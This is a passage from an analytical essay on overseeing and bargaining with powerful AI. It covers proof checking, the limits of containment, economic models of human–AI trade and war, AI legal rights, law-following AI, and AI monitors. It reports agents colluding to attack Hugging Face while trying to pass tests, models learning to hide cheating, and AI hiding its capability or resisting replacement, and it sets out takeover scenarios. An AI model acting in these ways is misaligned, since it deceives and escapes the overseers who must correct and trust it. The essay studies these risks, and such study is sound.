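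Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, and some to contain serious errors. He wants OpenAI to publish the model's failures too, which would help outsiders judge how far to trust an unchecked proof.

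A random sample could help in the meantime. If one in ten of the unchecked papers had a serious error, people who carefully read 30 papers chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a thousand did, the chance would be 3%. Sampling can show whether errors are common, but it can easily miss a rare but disastrous error.

A machine-checked proof may not verify the written proof that accompanies it. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, came with a written paper and machine-checked Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the code often set stricter conditions than the paper did, so it doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports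 that Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, says he believes results that the proof checker Lean has verified, but calls this basically an appeal to authority because he hasn't convinced himself by studying them. That seems right, but a proof checker deserves much more trust than most authorities because anyone can run it and it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof.

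People need access to a proof to check it. OpenAI has made a claim about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide whether they are convinced. Until the proof is released, everyone else has to rely on the physicists' judgement, however good proof-checking tools become.

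### Which policy questions have a quick check

Governments will want AI to answer questions outside mathematics. Some of the answers are nearly as easy to check as a matrix product, while others are harder to check than an unreadable manuscript.

| Question | What people can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Does this airline schedule give every crew the legal amount of rest? | A short program can test every shift | Whether the legal minimum is enough |
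| Can this hospital software send patient records outside the hospital? | A proof checker can rule it out, if someone states the property exactly | Whether the statement covers every kind of leak |
| Does this AI system have a serious security weakness? | Engineers can reproduce a weakness once somebody finds one | Whether there are others |
| Will this drug be safe over 20 years? | Trials can detect early and common harms | Rare and delayed harms |
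| Should a country accept more unemployment to reduce inflation? | Economists can test some of the forecasts | How much each harm matters |

In a common example from AI safety, a claim that a system has a security weakness is easy to check because the person who found it can demonstrate it. No such demonstration can show that the system has no weaknesses, which is what a regulator usually needs to know before a release. Debate can help, since a critic that knows of a weakness can point to it, but a critic's silence is only weak evidence that none exists.

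Regulators can make their own work easier by setting specific requirements. Inspectors can confirm that a system has access to only three named databases by checking its access against a list, whereas confirming that it is "safe" would mean searching for every possible danger. The narrower rule covers less, so lawmakers would have to decide which dangers it should address.

Deciding what a policy must achieve is like checking that a theorem states what was intended. Suppose an AI system produces a budget that meets every written requirement. Officials can confirm this by adding up the numbers, but the budget could still ruin a town that nobody thought to mention in the requirements. Wiener gave an early warning about this with his example of a war-playing machine that won on points even though the country was lost. As systems get better at meeting written requirements, outcomes depend more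 on whether people wrote the right ones.

### What the halting problem rules out

Some researchers have argued that reliably checking a superintelligence is logically impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) builds on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can correctly predict, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that ran the predictor on itself and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

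Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm. Suppose a checker could always say whether running a given program would harm people. Take any harmless program T and input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. If T stops, do something harmful.

The new program causes harm exactly when program T stops on input I. The checker could therefore determine whether T stops, for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible. So no program can identify every harmful program and clear every harmless one.

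The proof is sound, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no method can be right about *every* program, which leaves open whether any particular program can be checked. For example, it's easy to see that a program that prints one word and stops will harm nobody.

A checker can also approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject the rest. It will then reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. Many programming languages already won't run code that might misuse memory, including some code that would have been fine. A regulator could likewise require developers to supply a proof of safety, so that inspectors only have to check it. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent this, because checking a finite proof always ends.

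The same impossibility applies to ordinary software such as word processors, and people still test it. The practical obstacles are more serious. A proof needs an exact definition of harm, and nobody has one that covers everything an AI system might do. It also needs a system that people can analyse. In 2009 a team published a proof that the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years. A frontier model has billions or trillions of numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand.

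AI systems that are good at writing proofs could greatly reduce that effort, and the mathematics results make this more plausible than it was a year ago. The most realistic use may be proving things about the software around a model, such as the code that controls which files and machines it can reach. Those proofs wouldn't require anyone to understand the model.

Keep the Future Human, Aguirre's site, argues that anyone can predict that a top chess program will play chess and do nothing else, even though predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does. A general AI system is less predictable because the range of things it might do is also uncertain. Aguirre accepts that engineers could in principle build AI with guaranteed limits on its behaviour, but says current training methods don't provide such guarantees.

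### Reading a model's reasoning

People can check both what a system produces and how it works. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on the agents' written reasoning to work out why the agents had joined in. But models seem to be getting harder to monitor as they improve. OpenAI reported this without giving measurements, so outsiders can't tell how large the change is or whether it affects every developer.

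The tasks that models can do without written reasoning are getting longer. As this continues, people will be able to read less of the thinking behind a model's actions.

If AI reasoning became harder to monitor, Freivalds' test and Lean would be little affected, because neither depends on how the answer was produced. Debate would also be fairly robust, since the judge in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues never saw the debaters' private reasoning. The loss would be greater for investigators, who often need to know whether a harmful act was a mistake, and for anyone who has to stop an act whose effects appear only later.

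The amount of material is a problem even when the reasoning is readable. In Anthropic's sample week, people saw only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its monitoring system had flagged. Their ability to read a transcript mattered less than how well the automated filter had chosen which ones they saw.

Checking also can't fully establish a system's goals. Aguirre distinguishes a system that reliably acts as people want from one that cares about what they want, and compares the first to an employee who follows orders without commitment to the organisation. People can't easily tell the two apart by testing behaviour, and the difference may appear only when the system has enough power to act differently.

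In "Control Inversion", Aguirre argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them. Control requires accurate checks, but also the ability to act on them in time by changing the system's goals, overruling its decisions or shutting it down. The Hugging Face investigators reconstructed much of what the agents had done and why, but they did not publish their account until six weeks after the attack ended. A proof that the agents could not reach the internet would have covered much less, but people could have checked it before the test began.

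## Bargaining and trade between people and stronger AI

People may one day face AI systems they can neither check reliably nor shut down. Such a system might leave people in peace even if it cared nothing about them, as long as trading with them served its goals better than robbing or killing them. Whether self-interest is enough to keep people safe depends mainly on how much the system needs them, and for how long.

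### Thompson's four cases

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, draws on the economics of government, where researchers have long asked why strong rulers don't always plunder their subjects. The superintelligence in his model gives no weight to human welfare and tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Paperclips require zinc, which people own, and the superintelligence can either buy it or steal it. Thompson works through four cases, each meant to be bleaker for people than the last.

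In the first case, people can punish theft with fines, limits on electricity or computing power, or loss of internet access. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft. People punish a theft only if they would lose less by punishing it than by letting it pass. If they would lose 10 by letting it pass and 4 by punishing it, the AI expects punishment and trades. If they would lose 30 by punishing it, the AI expects no punishment and steals. Thompson adds that people might sensibly tolerate some thefts, as societies tolerate some crime. A clever AI could exploit this by committing many thefts that are each slightly too small to be worth punishing, so people might do better to punish a few at a loss to discourage the rest.

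In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas, and people can move some of their production there. If the AI steals everything now, it loses future income, so it has a reason to "skim", taking enough to profit but not so much that people leave. This works only if people can get away, the rival they move to takes less than the AI they left, and the rivals don't collude. The last assumption looks doubtful for copies of one model, given how readily OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face.

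In the third case, one AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who settles in one place takes less than one who is passing through, because he wants his victims to keep producing. Suppose the AI can take everything once, which is worth 100, after which people produce nothing worth taking. Alternatively, it can take 40 in every period, which leaves people enough to carry on. Let δ be how much the next period counts relative to this one. Taking 40 for ever is worth

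40 + 40δ + 40δ² + … = 40 / (1 − δ)

which is more than 100 when δ is above 0.6. An AI that values the next period's zinc at more than 60% of this period's would therefore restrain itself. If people still produced a little after the theft, so that the AI could take 20 in each later period, δ would have to be above 0.75.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software has no natural lifespan. That is plausible, but patience also depends on expecting to stay in charge. An AI that expected its developer to replace it next month would have good reason to take what it could get now rather than wait. Some safety researchers want to build short-sighted AI because a system without long-term plans has less reason to seek power. Thompson warns that this could backfire if the system became powerful anyway.

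A bigger problem is that the AI might be able to run the mines without people after taking them. If its own machines earned it 50 per period, theft would bring in 100 at once and 50 in every later period, which beats 40 per period however patient the AI is. Patience might even make things worse, since a patient AI would be more willing to spend years building the machines. Thompson's formula excludes this possibility by assuming that the AI always earns less after a theft than it would by taxing people, which is true only while it needs them.

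In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to protect future output. People can respond by producing only what they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that people haven't produced, so to get any it has to pay them in advance. If trading for the zinc is worth 50 to the AI, and ignoring people and looking elsewhere is worth 40, it will pay in advance as long as a later gain is worth at least 0.8 times as much to it as the same gain now. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule.

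Oddly, people do better here than under the patient ruler, because the AI pays them. In Thompson's model, people can withhold their work in this case but have no choices under the patient ruler. Withholding work would take enormous discipline from billions of people. A much stronger AI could also threaten them until they worked, but Thompson doesn't include that option here.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which the AI takes everything, happens only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI gives too little weight to the future.

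### Mohseni's condition for a bargain

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks for more than survival. A relationship counts as mutually beneficial in this model only if people are better off than they were before AI, and the AI is better off than it would be without people. The two sides divide one unit of resources, and the result depends on three quantities:

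- Independence, θ, is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing without them and 1 if it doesn't need them at all.
- Conflict cost is what a side loses if the two fail to agree. For the AI it is a fraction γ of its full output, and for people it is a fraction of the welfare they had before AI.
- Alignment, α, is the weight the AI gives to human welfare relative to its own goal. An indifferent AI has an α of 0.

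In Mohseni's calculations, people who receive a share x of the resources have welfare

u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s measures how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive for them, s is 5, and a fifth of the resources gives them the same welfare as before. Call the share they need x_h.

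Proposition 1 says that, with an indifferent AI, some division leaves both sides better off if and only if

θ < 1 − max(x_h, m)

where m is the smallest share that keeps human labour and institutions going. To see why, compare what the AI gets with and without people. If it gives them a share x, it keeps 1 − x of its full output. On its own it gets θ, so it will give up less than 1 − θ. People have to get more than x_h.

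When x_h is 0.2 and m is at most 0.2, a bargain that benefits both sides exists only if the AI's independence is below 0.8. At an independence of 0.7, both sides benefit if people get any share between 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.85, the AI would give up less than 0.15, but people would need more than 0.2 to benefit.

The condition compares what an AI produces with people to what it produces without them. A system that becomes a thousand times as capable produces a thousand times as much in both cases, so its capability doesn't affect the result. Trade stops protecting people when machines can replace what people supply. Mohseni assumes that an AI's independence from people grows with its capability. That seems likely in the long run, but a very capable system could still depend for years on human technicians to repair its data centres.

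Once the AI is fully independent, it no longer needs people's work, so only the damage they could do gives it a reason to share anything. Mohseni shows that the fraction of the AI's output people can destroy, γ, must then exceed x_h, which is a fifth in the example. Before full independence, people's work also gives them leverage, and the two kinds add up. If θ is 0.9, the AI's remaining dependence on people contributes 0.1, so they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of its output to bring the total above a fifth.

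The table shows how these limits change with s, assuming that m is never larger than the share people need.

| How many times as productive AI makes people's resources | Share people need | Independence at which trade alone fails | Output people must be able to destroy if the AI is fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | Over 50% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.8 | Over 20% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.95 | Over 5% |
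| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | Over 1% |

Rapid growth therefore helps people a lot, because a small share of output would be enough for them. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that there is a limit to how much technology can reduce these needs. People's ability to do damage may also shrink relative to the AI's economy. If they can destroy 20 units, that is 40% of an output of 50 but 2% of an output of 1,000. The threat must also be credible, as in Thompson's first case, but wrecking power stations and data centres would hurt people as well as the AI.

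### Why a possible bargain may not happen

Proposition 1 gives the conditions under which a good bargain exists, but it doesn't show that the two sides will agree on it. Each side will accept anything better than what it would get if talks failed, and people could then lose much of what they had before AI. Suppose failure would halve their welfare and the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. With s at 5, people would settle for about 8% of the resources, although they need 20% to live as well as before. This could happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them.

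Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. The condition for a bargain held in 62.3% of them, but the agreement actually reached with an indifferent AI left people better off than they were before AI in only 36.8%. The gap comes from the AI's bargaining power. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose, so they aren't probabilities.

Competition can help either side. If several AIs compete for people's cooperation, they may bid the human share up towards 1 − θ. But if several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have if talks failed, no matter how badly the AI needs the product. People who jointly control something irreplaceable, such as advanced chip factories, could hold out much longer. Whether everyone else benefits depends on how that group treats them.

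Economists often respond to worries about human usefulness by citing comparative advantage. Even if an AI is better at everything, it may gain by leaving some tasks to people and spending its own time on more valuable ones. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect people to remain useful for a while, but it doesn't show that they add more than they consume. If a person's work is worth 10 to the AI, and the land and energy that support the person could produce 50 in other uses, an AI indifferent to people would gain more by taking the land and energy.

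Some unequal partners in nature stay together, such as cells and the mitochondria inside them. Mohseni counters that one single-celled organism, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the mitochondrion's work. The United States also lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

An AI that cares about people could give them enough without needing them. Mohseni calculates how much it would have to care if it were fully independent and had all the bargaining power:

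α > κ / (κ + u′(x_h))

Here κ is how much the AI can produce per unit of resources, and u′(x_h) is how much people gain from slightly more resources when they have just enough. When s is 5, α must be above about 0.84 if κ is 10 and about 0.998 if κ is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units used for each side's payoffs. The rise towards 1 depends on the stronger assumption that the AI's appetite for resources keeps growing relative to people's needs. An AI that could be satisfied would need much less alignment. Mohseni also argues that competition among AI variants would erode alignment unless somebody reliably punished the misaligned ones.

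### Avoiding ruin or living as well as before

Thompson sounds much more optimistic than Mohseni, partly because they measure success differently. Thompson asks whether people avoid losing everything, while Mohseni asks whether they are better off than before AI. If a patient AI ruler left people 10% of the resources, they would have about 62% of their former welfare with s at 5. Thompson would count this as avoiding catastrophe, but Mohseni would count it as a failed bargain.

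Thompson's standard is very low. He writes that an AI might enslave people and still provide them with healthcare and education if this maximised their long-term output. Few people who hope for coexistence have that in mind. His standard is still useful, because a bad life under a stronger AI is different from extinction, and a policy could prevent one without preventing the other.

The two models also make different assumptions about whether the AI still needs people. Thompson's patient ruler always gains from keeping people productive, while Mohseni's model allows that gain to disappear. I expect Mohseni's assumption to be closer to the truth for a system that far surpasses humans at nearly everything and has capable robots.

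In Mohseni's account, Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argues that an AI which no longer needs people has less reason to harm them. Thompson agrees that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to steal. An AI that doesn't want human labour also has no motive to enslave anyone. Mohseni accepts that people could keep everything they had if the AI could get what it wanted elsewhere. But an AI that wanted more and more resources might outbid people for land and energy without attacking them. People who care about being able to correct the AI, as well as about what they consume, would also need it to be somewhat aligned.

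An independent AI could also harm people by accident, for example through pollution. Thompson suggests that people might pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer if it wanted nothing they had.

### Property and contract rights for AI

Trade also requires some assurance that the other side will keep its word. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes such assurance impossible. AI companies own their systems, and a company whose AI shared 40% of the company's goals would replace it with one that shared 80%. An AI that wants to achieve its own goals therefore has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act first. Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

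Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Some invented payoffs, with people's first, show the structure:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI does, people get more by attacking, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and each gets a payoff of 1, when each would have had 3 if neither had attacked.

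Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for basic wrongs, as corporations can. An AI might then trade people a cancer cure for computing power to use for its own goals. No court could enforce a contract not to destroy the other side, because nobody would be left to sue. But many small contracts would make peace more valuable. If trade raises each side's payoff from mutual peace from 3 to 7, peace becomes better than a successful surprise attack, which yields 5.

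With these numbers, though, attacking is still the best response to an attack, so both sides could fight simply because each expects the other to. Rights would make peace stable but would not guarantee that the two sides reach it.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would work less well than a right to make contracts. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more capable. It also gives the AI something only by taking it from people, whereas a contract can benefit both.

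Property rights would give AIs some of the access and resources that Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep from them. Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI could use its contracts to gain power, but think the incentives for peace make this less likely than it seems. They limit their argument to "moderate-power" systems, which have roughly human ability, with wide margins on either side. They accept that much stronger systems may need nothing from people, but think comparative advantage could keep people useful to some superintelligent ones.

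The proposal seems most promising for this middle period. Mohseni objects that contracts keep an AI peaceful only while continued trade is worth more to it than breaking the rules, and that the gains from trade vanish as it becomes independent. An AI with property might even become independent sooner by buying robots, though its rights would still make the people who sold them richer for a while.

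### Why they might fight anyway

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, and fighting destroys 20% of it. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total from war, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 0.4. The political scientist James Fearon used this kind of model to explain why rational opponents sometimes fight even though such splits exist.

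The two sides may disagree about who would win a war. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no split can give both that much. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI because tests measure AI abilities badly, there has never been such a war to learn from, and leaders may assume that AI will always be docile. Either side might also bluff about its strength.

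Mohseni raises another problem for rules based on capability thresholds. If people would halt any highly capable AI, even an aligned one has a reason to hide its ability, provided that it would lose little by hiding it and the hiding would be hard to detect. Catching an AI hiding its ability would then be only weak evidence that it was hostile.

Opponents may also fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal. This commitment problem becomes severe when one side is gaining power. Suppose people and an AI divide one unit in each of two rounds, and the winner of a war in the first round gets whatever survives from both. People have an 80% chance of winning now but would have only a 10% chance in the second round. If war destroys 20%, fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.28 to them. If they wait, the AI might give them everything in the first round, but in the second it only has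 to offer a little over 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Waiting is therefore worth at most about 1.08, so they fight.

Both sides would do better under a binding deal that gave people 0.7 in each of the two rounds than they would in a war. People would get 1.4 in total, and the AI would get 0.6 instead of the 0.32 it could expect from war. But nothing would force the AI to keep the deal once it was stronger.

People might halt AI development instead of fighting. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halted an indifferent AI in 65% of the possible later situations, although a binding deal could have left both sides better off. When the AI's alignment was 0.8, the share rose to 86%, because people already had good terms and so had more to lose by continuing. The share fell to zero only once alignment passed about 0.995. Making an AI somewhat kinder may make people less willing to let it become stronger.

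Goldstein also worries that a war with AI might not stay limited. Human enemies often respect obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to respect them too. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides would have fewer natural places to stop. Goldstein suggests giving AIs territory or a role in democratic politics, measuring their abilities better, and capping improvements in capability. The limits Altman and Brockman propose could also help here, because slower changes in power leave more time to renegotiate. A deal about off switches would be harder, because accepting an off switch would itself make the AI weaker.

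The same commitment problem could arise between countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that a state might attack a rival that was about to develop superintelligence, because it couldn't trust the rival's promises afterwards.

Goldstein leaves out AI systems dramatically stronger than people, because they would not bargain with us, just as people don't bargain with ants when stepping on an ant-hill. A reader of his introductory post, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, objected similarly that negotiation looks like "a small part of the ants' survival problem". Against systems that strong, any protection for people has to come from something other than their own ability to fight.

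### Hanson's case for shared law

Hanson proposes that people could live off their savings under the same law as the AIs. His proposal doesn't depend on AIs wanting anything from people or fearing them, because AIs that traded and invested with each other would need secure property and enforceable contracts. If some AIs robbed human owners, others might wonder whether they would be robbed next.

In Mohseni's terms, that loss of trust is a conflict cost, although people don't have to inflict it themselves. Suppose people own 1% of everything and can live well on it. AIs would lose by robbing them if doing so made AIs trust each other less and reduced their output by more than 1%. Mohseni's main results treat all AIs as a single party, which removes the reason Hanson's AIs would need law. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger than those results suggest if many AIs with separate interests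 share power. The argument doesn't apply to Thompson's single ruler, and it is much weaker for copies that already trust each other.

It also protects only people who own something. If automation pushes wages down far enough, people without savings would need a share of the property owned by other people or by AIs.

History gives some reason to doubt that robbing one group endangers everyone's property. In 1290 King Edward I expelled the Jews from England and seized their houses and the debts that people owed them. The same year he enacted Quia Emptores, a statute on the sale of land that is still in force in England. Other landowners evidently didn't conclude that property law had collapsed, because they could easily tell who was in the targeted group.

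AIs could draw an equally clear line between themselves and people, though mixed ownership would make this harder. If people and AIs held shares in the same companies, and some AIs held them on behalf of human clients, cancelling the human shares would also hurt AIs. Mohseni's remaining objection is that once people have no leverage, enforcement has to come from either another AI, in which case it matters whether that AI cares about people, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment.

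## Laws addressed to AI systems and who could enforce them

Current AI laws apply to people and companies, and they work because a court can find a developer and fine it. If AI systems acted for themselves, or ran on machines that no company controlled, lawmakers would need rules that bind the systems themselves. Hanson's hope that people could live safely under a law shared with AIs also depends on such rules and on someone strong enough to enforce them.

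### What it takes to bind an AI system

The threat of punishment can restrain an AI system only if people can identify the system and show that it broke the law. The system must also have something to lose that an enforcer can take away.

Identifying an AI system is harder than identifying a driver, who has one body and one licence. "The system" could mean a set of weights, one running copy of them, or a copy together with its memory and tools. Suppose a thousand copies work towards the same goal and a court has one deleted. The other 999 can continue the work, so the penalty hardly matters. A serious penalty would have to reach every copy, and the enforcer would need to know where they all were.

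It can be hard to prove that an AI system broke the law, even when everyone knows what it did, because many offences depend on the offender's state of mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent don't apply straightforwardly to AI, and that lawmakers may have to amend the law. A court could use a system's written reasoning as evidence, though a system that expected this might write reasoning that looks innocent. Lawmakers could also use strict liability, which doesn't require proof of a state of mind and already applies to keepers of dangerous animals in many countries.

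The right penalty depends on what the system wants. If breaking a rule gains it g, and it has a probability q of losing L, the threat works when

q · L > g

Regulators can estimate L for a company because companies want money. A fine can't deter an AI system that owns no property, and the threat of deletion may do little to deter one whose run is about to end anyway. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face risked failing their own tasks to help the group, so even a threat to their scores might not have stopped them.

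Developers can also penalise a system during training, which changes the system instead of threatening it. But Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, warns that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. If a penalty teaches a system to hide its cheating, the system is less likely to be caught and can have more reason to break the rule than before.

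### Liability and legal personhood

Courts have long applied the law to things as well as people. In admiralty law, a claimant can sue a ship, and the court can hold it in port until someone pays. In 1827, the US Supreme Court held in the case of the ship *Palmyra* that courts could confiscate a ship for piracy without first convicting anyone. This let courts act when the owner was abroad and out of reach. But a ship is valuable, is in only one place and has to enter a port eventually, whereas a model that has copied itself onto stolen computers may leave nothing for a court to seize.

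In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers might use the robots' status to escape liability. The Commission did not adopt the idea.

A Canadian case shows that this worry was reasonable. Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline in effect told a tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay compensation. If it had accepted the argument, the customer would have had a claim against the chatbot, which had no money to pay it.

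Legal personhood for AI would be safest if victims could sue the AI system as well as everyone they could already sue. If a system that owned $1 million caused $50 million of damage, its victims could still claim the other $49 million from the company that ran it. An AI system could also have legal duties without having a person's rights, so lawmakers can require it to obey the law without first deciding whether it deserves rights.

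### Building systems to obey the law

An AI system that obeys the law anyway does not need to be punished. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) propose "law-following AI", agents that refuse to do anything illegal even when it would benefit the people they work for. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they base this proposal on the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. That law assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law, and this duty helps stop their employers from profiting by harming others.

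A factory manager who wants to dump toxic waste in a river needs a driver, and the driver may refuse for fear of being arrested too. An AI agent that obeyed every order would remove this obstacle. OpenAI's Boaz Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, likewise worries that AI tax officials told to go after the government's opponents would not resign, leak or blow the whistle.

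*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes legal alignment as a new field of research on why and how AI should obey the law. It calls waiting for a solution reckless, and notes that society has not rejected autonomous agents, despite an old prediction that it would unless someone could credibly make them safe.

One advantage of law-following AI is that developers can test for obedience before release, when mistakes do less harm. Another is that laws are public and, in a democracy, are made by people whom voters can remove, unlike a company's list of values. But a system that knows the law may still break it, just as the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that this was unethical. Law-following is therefore a kind of alignment with a narrower goal than human values as a whole, and nobody has shown that this goal is easier to achieve.

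### Vague, conflicting and unjust laws

Many laws require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word precisely. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined law in 1897 as predictions of what courts will do. An AI system could apply this definition by estimating the chance that a court would find an action illegal, and refusing if the chance was too high. The limit is hard to set. At 1%, the system would refuse a lot of ordinary business, since lawyers can rarely be 99% sure that an action is legal. At 10%, a system that took a million actions just under the limit would break the law nearly 100,000 times.

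A system that is good at predicting how courts will rule will also be good at finding loopholes. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* points out that some actions are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For instance, large numbers of AI agents might learn to get around safeguards against financial market manipulation. Tax law offers a partial remedy. Since 2013, Britain has had a general rule against tax arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as reasonable, and tax officials must consult an independent panel before applying it. A similar rule for AI might catch many loopholes, but a panel of people would work far more slowly than the systems it judged.

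Laws can also conflict. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft fought the demand in court for more than four years, until Congress changed the law. An AI agent in a similar position should probably stop and pass the question to people who can argue it openly. This is a sensible default as long as such conflicts are rare enough for people to handle.

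Unjust laws are the hardest case. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens in the northern states to help capture people who escaped from slavery. Many refused, and some juries would not convict those who helped fugitives. An AI that strictly followed the law would have helped capture the fugitives.

Barak opposes letting AI systems judge which laws deserve obedience, partly because a model usually sees only a small part of the situation. A model on a classified network can't go home, read the news or talk to a neighbour, as a human official can. He also thinks it undemocratic for companies to build systems that would leak state secrets whenever the systems judged it right. "AI should serve humanity, not lead it," he writes. He would rather give courts, legislatures, journalists and citizens strong AI of their own. An AI monitor could read every document in an agency, and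 people could then erase its memory, so it could safely see more secrets than a human inspector could.

A compromise would let an AI system decline to take part in something it judges deeply wrong, but not leak, lie or sabotage. That would preserve some of what the northern juries did without giving AI a general power to overrule governments. Barak expects strong pressure to use models that refuse less in classified work, where refusals might matter most.

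Strict obedience to the law would still be a useful protection against coups, because an order to seize a parliament is illegal until the coup has succeeded. A law-following army would have ignored the general who sent tanks into Valencia in 1981. Obedience to the law would help much less against a government that changed the law first. And if two people both claimed to be president, the systems would need a way to determine which court's ruling to follow.

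### AI systems as police

Barak wants AI to monitor AI because human police could not keep up with millions of fast AI systems, and people can check only so much. He argues that today's models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures relate to the task they were given. A model might cheat on a programming task, but it doesn't pretend to work on the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated plan. If he is right, a monitor told to look for cheating will not conspire with the model it watches, because they share no secret goal.

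More monitoring would then catch more violations. If each monitor independently catches 60% of them, five monitors together catch 99%. But if all the monitors miss the same fifth of violations, adding more of them cannot raise the total above 80%. Models from one developer, trained on similar data by similar methods, could easily share such a blind spot, which is another reason to choose AI reviewers from several developers.

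The attack by OpenAI's agents, which Hugging Face disclosed three days after Barak published this argument, is mixed evidence about his claim. The agents were trying to pass their tests, so their misbehaviour was related to their tasks, as he expected. But hundreds of them worked together against the rules, which shows that agents don't need a secret long-term plan to collude. None of them had been told to act as a monitor, so the attack didn't directly test whether monitors would join in.

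AI police would also need to be stronger than the systems they police. Barak argued in July that if intelligence grows with computing power, and good actors have much more of it than bad ones, defence could win in many settings. According to Zvi, Barak argued in late 2026 that aligned AI systems must stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Zvi adds that Barak does not expect the current path to achieve this, and thinks people would quickly lose control.

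A large lead in computing power may not be enough for law-abiding AI systems to stop a hostile one. Suppose the law-abiding systems have 90 units of computing power and must protect 100 targets, while the hostile system has 10 units and can attack any one of them. If the defenders divide their power evenly, each target gets 0.9 units, and the attacker can use about 11 times as much against the target it chooses. Defence works better when one effort protects many targets, as when a single software update fixes a flaw for every user. Barak thinks AI will help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity for reasons like this, but he is less sure about biological weapons.

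The plan also needs enforcers that people can trust, and AI companies don't claim to have them yet. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak wrote that more capable models had become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Pachocki said in September that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate*.

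AI enforcers strong enough to stop every other AI system could also take power. In 193 AD, the Praetorian Guard killed Pertinax, the Roman emperor it was supposed to protect, and auctioned the throne to a rich senator. AI enforcers would be in an even stronger position if they controlled which systems could run, because banks, hospitals and armies might all depend on those systems.

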